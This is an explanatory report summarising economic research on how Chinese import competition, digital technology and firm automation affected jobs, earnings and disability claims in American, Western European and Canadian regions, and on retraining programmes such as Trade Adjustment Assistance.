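By about 2013, the American areas that faced the most Chinese competition had regained as many jobs as they had lost. But many of the people who worked in their factories in 2000 were still earning less in 2019 than they would have without that competition, because other people held most of the new jobs.

### American places, 2000–2019

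In *Places versus people*, Autor and colleagues followed nearly all private-sector employees in 43 states, along with most state and local government staff, from 2000 to 2019. Employers' unemployment insurance filings showed each person's workplace, industry and earnings, and census and tax records added age, sex, schooling, race and country of birth. They compared commuting zones by how much Chinese imports grew in their industries between 2000 and 2007. They held the overall share of factory jobs constant, so the comparison was between areas with similar shares of factory jobs but different kinds of factories.

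The table applies their estimates to an imaginary area with 100,000 working-age residents in 2000. Its import exposure is one standard deviation above average, which puts it between about the 80th and 90th percentiles. All changes are relative to an area with average exposure.

| | By 2010 | By 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Factory jobs | −800 | −1,400 |
| Other jobs | +500 | +3,500 |
| All jobs | −300 | +2,100 |
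| Employment rate | −1.4 points | about −1 point |

About 10,600 of the area's 100,000 residents would have worked in factories in 2000, and the area would have lost roughly one in seven of those jobs by 2019. The loss kept growing even though China's share of the American market for manufactured goods levelled off after 2007.

The area ends up with 2,100 more jobs but a lower employment rate, because its working-age population grew faster than its jobs. Autor and colleagues estimate the extra population growth at 3% to 5%, depending on the controls. If 75,000 of the 100,000 residents had jobs in 2000 and the population grew by an extra 4%, 77,100 of 104,000 people would have jobs, or 74.1% instead of 75%. The estimated fall for 2019 is not statistically distinguishable from zero, so the evidence that the employment rate failed to rise is stronger than the evidence that it stayed lower.

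The new jobs paid less than the old ones. More than half of the gains were in health care and education, and most of the rest were in shops, restaurants and hotels. Of the net increase in jobs, 62% was in the lowest-paid third of the national earnings range and 6% in the highest-paid third. The entire net increase was in industries that pay below-average wage premiums.

Workers without a college degree did worst. In the hypothetical area, they would have 590 fewer jobs in industries with above-average premiums and 840 more in industries with below-average ones. Graduates gained jobs in both kinds of industry and took more than 95% of the net increase in jobs.

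The new jobs also went to different people. Women took about three-quarters of the net increase. Nearly all of the increase went to US-born Hispanic workers and foreign-born workers, mainly Asian. The net losses fell on US-born white and Black workers without degrees. Black workers held only 9% of factory jobs in 2000, but those without degrees bore nearly as much of the net loss as white workers without degrees, who were far more numerous.

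### Why former factory workers did not fill the new jobs

Factory employment in the exposed areas fell mainly because fewer young people took factory jobs. People who were under 18 in 2000 account for more than half of the decline. Factory workers moving to other sectors in the same area account, on net, for 14% of the decline and only 6% of the growth in other jobs. Most of that growth came from young people starting work, and much of the rest from adults with no recorded American job in 2000, many of them immigrants.

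Fewer people left areas that lost factories, contrary to what economists had expected. In the imaginary area, about 290 fewer workers would have left for jobs elsewhere by 2019, and about 580 fewer would have arrived from other areas.

Autor and colleagues also followed the people who had factory jobs in 2000, wherever they went. Out of every 1,000 in an area with the higher exposure, by 2019:

- 12 fewer were still in a factory in the same area;
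- 16 fewer had a job in another area;
- 25 more had a job in another sector in the same area.

Exposed factory workers therefore left manufacturing more often than others. But 25 in 1,000 is only about 260 of the area's 10,600 factory workers, far fewer than the 3,500 extra jobs outside manufacturing.

The share of these workers with any job was almost one percentage point lower by 2010, and most of that gap had closed by 2019. The damage to their pay lasted longer. Those who started in the lowest-paid third lost the most jobs, and fewer of them reached the top third. Those in the middle third became more likely to fall to the bottom, and even those who stayed in a local factory were less likely to move up. The best-paid factory workers lost jobs in the 2000s but had nearly caught up by 2019. In the working-paper version, Autor and colleagues describe the former factory workers as ageing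 in place while the community changed around them.

Few factory workers in exposed areas changed sector, so the firms that Bloom and co-authors found switching from manufacturing to services must have staffed the new work mostly with other people.

Factory workers may have stayed where they were because they lacked savings or depended on relatives nearby. House prices fall in a declining town, which makes it cheaper to stay and leaves owners with less money if they sell. The towns that employed similar workers were often losing factories too. Autor and colleagues can't tell which of these reasons mattered most.

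They also suggest why services grew in places that were earning less from manufacturing. Retired factory workers' Social Security pensions and Medicare, the federal health insurance for older people, pay for nurses, pharmacists and clinics. Recent graduates and immigrants move in to do the work, and their children need schools. The local numbers of both children and older people did rise, which is consistent with this explanation, but nobody has traced the money. If it is right, federal spending on retired residents paid for part of the recovery.

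Studies of the period up to about 2007 link Chinese competition to lower local tax revenue, more crime, more deaths from risky behaviour and more children in poverty. Whether these effects lasted is still unknown.

### Western Europe and Canada

Barreto and colleagues used nearly the same method for nine Western European countries and Canada, and took their American figures from Autor and colleagues. For Europe they counted imports from Central and Eastern Europe as well as from China. The table shows the effect of one standard deviation more exposure by 2018, in percentage points of the initial working-age population.

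| | Factory jobs | Other jobs | All jobs | When gains elsewhere outweighed factory losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | −1.4 | +2.7 | +1.4 | from 2013 |
| Germany | −1.0 | +2.1 | +1.1 | from the start |
| Western Europe (nine countries, including Germany) | −0.5 | +0.7 | +0.2 | from 2015 |
| Canada | −0.4 | no clear gain | still lower | not by 2018 |

Barreto and colleagues calculate that these losses amount to one in seven factory jobs in the United States, one in ten in Western Europe and one in 23 in Canada. For Western Europe, they assume that factories employed 5% of working-age adults in 2002, which looks low for a group that includes Germany and Italy. If the true share was closer to 10%, as in Canada, the same fall would amount to one in 20 factory jobs.

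Movement between sectors was as rare in Europe as in the United States. It accounts for 12% of the decline in factory employment in Western Europe, and movement between regions accounts for another 13%. More factory workers in the exposed European regions ended up without a job and stayed out of work. The data probably overstate this somewhat, because they count people who became self-employed or took a job abroad as out of work.

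The new European jobs were better than the American ones. They were mostly in health, education and business services, and were not concentrated in low-paying industries. But here too, newcomers filled a large part of the new jobs, in this case workers from Central and Eastern Europe, after Western European countries lifted restrictions on their movement.

Barreto and colleagues describe a study of six rich countries from 1975 to 2023 in which more than half of the places hit by industrial restructuring held up or recovered within a decade. These places tended to have universities, a broad service sector and a younger population. Boston replaced its factories with medical research, and Pittsburgh eventually made up for its lost steel jobs with health care, robotics and software. Philadelphia struggled despite having major universities.

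### Digital technology

Barreto and colleagues repeated the exercise for digital technology. To measure each region's exposure, they counted patents filed worldwide between 2012 and 2021 in 40 digital technologies, matched them to industries by comparing the wording of patents and industry descriptions, and weighted the counts by the region's industry mix. One standard deviation more exposure raised total employment between 2012 and 2017 by 0.4 percentage points in Europe and the United States, and by 2.0 points in Canada. Most of the new jobs were in services to businesses and in non-routine occupations.

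Regions lost jobs where the technologies suited industries with many routine manual workers, such as machinery. Germany was the exception, perhaps because its firms retrain people for other roles. The losses were mainly in small and medium-sized firms, and the regional decline came entirely from people leaving employment rather than moving to other regions. The gains came mainly from people starting work, many straight from education, so, as with imports, they mostly went to different people from those who lost out.

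Patents record what inventors hoped to sell rather than what local employers bought. The most exposed regions also tend to be cities with many graduates, which might have grown quickly anyway. Barreto and colleagues controlled for earlier employment trends, but five years is a short period for separating the effect of a technology from a boom in the places that use it.

### Workers whose employers automated

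*What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate* (Bessen, Goos and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens to a firm's staff when it automates, which area studies can't show. It uses a Dutch business survey that records how much firms pay outside specialists for automation, including self-service checkouts, warehouse systems and automated customer service as well as factory equipment.

In their 2020 draft, Bessen and colleagues explain that firms spend on automation in bursts. They counted a firm as automating in a year when this spending was at least three times its usual share of costs. About 10,400 of their 35,600 firms had such a burst between 2000 and 2016. They used the timing of the bursts to estimate the effect on workers who had been at the firm for at least three years, because firms that automate were already growing differently from firms that never do.

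Over five years, these workers lost 9% of one year's earnings, or €3,600 for someone on €40,000 a year. They worked fewer days because more of them left the firm and spent time without a job, but their daily pay did not fall noticeably. Unemployment and other benefits replaced only part of the loss, and some older workers retired early. Older and middle-educated workers and those at small firms lost the most. Spending on computers caused no such losses.

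The 9% average includes people who kept their jobs, so those who left must have lost far more. Even so, *Automatic Reaction* (2023), an earlier version of the study, concluded that automation displaces far fewer workers than mass layoffs do, and more gradually.

### Robots, imports and disability benefits

In the United States, workers who lost jobs to imports moved onto disability benefits, while people in areas that gained robots applied for them less often. Social Security Disability Insurance pays people who have worked long enough to qualify and whose health prevents them from working. Altindag and colleagues found that one more robot per thousand workers lowered applications by about 8 per 100,000 working-age residents between 2004 and 2016. The fall was largest among people aged 55 to 64, at 13 per 100,000. Across the 557 commuting zones, that is about 35,000 fewer applications a year,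 which they value at $3.4 billion in future benefits and medical costs.

Robots could have this effect by taking over heavy and dangerous work. Other researchers have found fewer workplace injuries after firms adopted robots in the United States, Germany and Italy. Robots may also have helped growing employers, so that people in poor health kept their jobs and had no reason to apply. The health evidence is mixed, however. One study found more sick leave in Norwegian factories that adopted robots, and another found more overdose deaths in American areas with more robots.

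The fall in applications appears only when the data run to 2015 or later, not when they end in 2013. As with the employment estimates from the same study, most of the evidence comes from car-making areas, and the margin of error may be too narrow. When Altindag and colleagues controlled for changes in local car employment, to check whether the car industry's recovery explained the result, the estimate barely moved. They also found a fall in applications using a different measure of automation, the local share of routine jobs. These checks make the finding fairly credible for the 2010s, but it offers little evidence about the years before 2007, when robots did reduce employment.

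Timing partly explains the contrast with imports. The research on trade and disability covers mainly the 1990s and 2000s, and employers were hiring again by the time applications fell in the areas with robots. Total applications can also fall even when robots push some people onto benefits. A separate study by Di Giacomo and Lerch found that some workers who left employment after robots arrived went on to receive disability payments.

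Import competition and automation probably still differ in how they eliminate jobs. Import competition often closes a plant or ends production there, so everyone on the line loses work at once, in a town where similar plants are also shrinking. A firm that automates usually stays open and can find other work for some of its staff, as German car makers did. In both cases, young people lose access to factory jobs.

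The Dutch and American studies of older workers cover different groups, so their results need not conflict. The Dutch study follows the staff of firms that automated and finds that older workers lost more from automation. The American study also counts people hired by other employers, and it finds that employment among older people rose where robots spread.

### Retraining and other help

Trade Adjustment Assistance, an American federal programme for people who lost their jobs to foreign competition, paid for retraining and extended their unemployment benefits while they studied. Its legal authority lapsed on 1 July 2022, and since then the Department of Labor has been able to serve only workers who had already qualified. Evaluations disagree about whether the programme worked.

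Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained*, has the best evidence that Trade Adjustment Assistance, the federal program that retrains workers who lose jobs to foreign competition, raised their earnings. Government investigators decided which groups of laid-off workers qualified, and some approved more cases than others. Because cases were assigned to investigators almost at random, similar groups could get different decisions. Hyman used 20 years of earnings records to compare workers whose cases were approved with those whose cases were denied. The approved workers earned about $50,000 more in total over the next ten years, although their yearly advantage had disappeared by the end of that time.

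The Heritage Foundation's *Trade Adjustment Assistance* cites four earlier evaluations, the latest by Mathematica Policy Research in 2012, that found the programme did not improve participants' employment. Heritage is a conservative research group that urged Congress to let the programme expire. The evaluations compared participants with non-participants, and people who sign up for retraining may be those with the worst prospects. Training can also last two years, during which participants earn little, so its benefits take a long time to show. Hyman's method accounts for who signs up, which is a good reason to give his result more weight.

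The programme covered job losses from trade, so a welder whose employer replaced him with a robot usually didn't qualify. It was also of limited use to older workers, who had fewer years left to benefit from new skills. It therefore offered people aged 50 and over wage insurance, which made up part of the lost pay when they took a lower-paid job. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) recommends combining this kind of compensation with help finding new work.

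Governments can also pay people to move. Austria gives unemployed people who accept a job in another region up to €260 a month for travel and up to €400 a month for a second home. Evidence on who leaves declining areas suggests such grants will reach only a minority, because many people stay for family reasons or because they own a house they can't sell for much.

The alternative is to support the place by investing in transport, education or local firms. Barreto and colleagues favour combining this with help for individuals. In the exposed American areas, though, immigrants and young graduates took most of the new jobs, so subsidising more jobs there may benefit them more than former factory workers. Autor and colleagues expect both groups to gain something, but few researchers have tested whether such policies reduce the harm from import competition.
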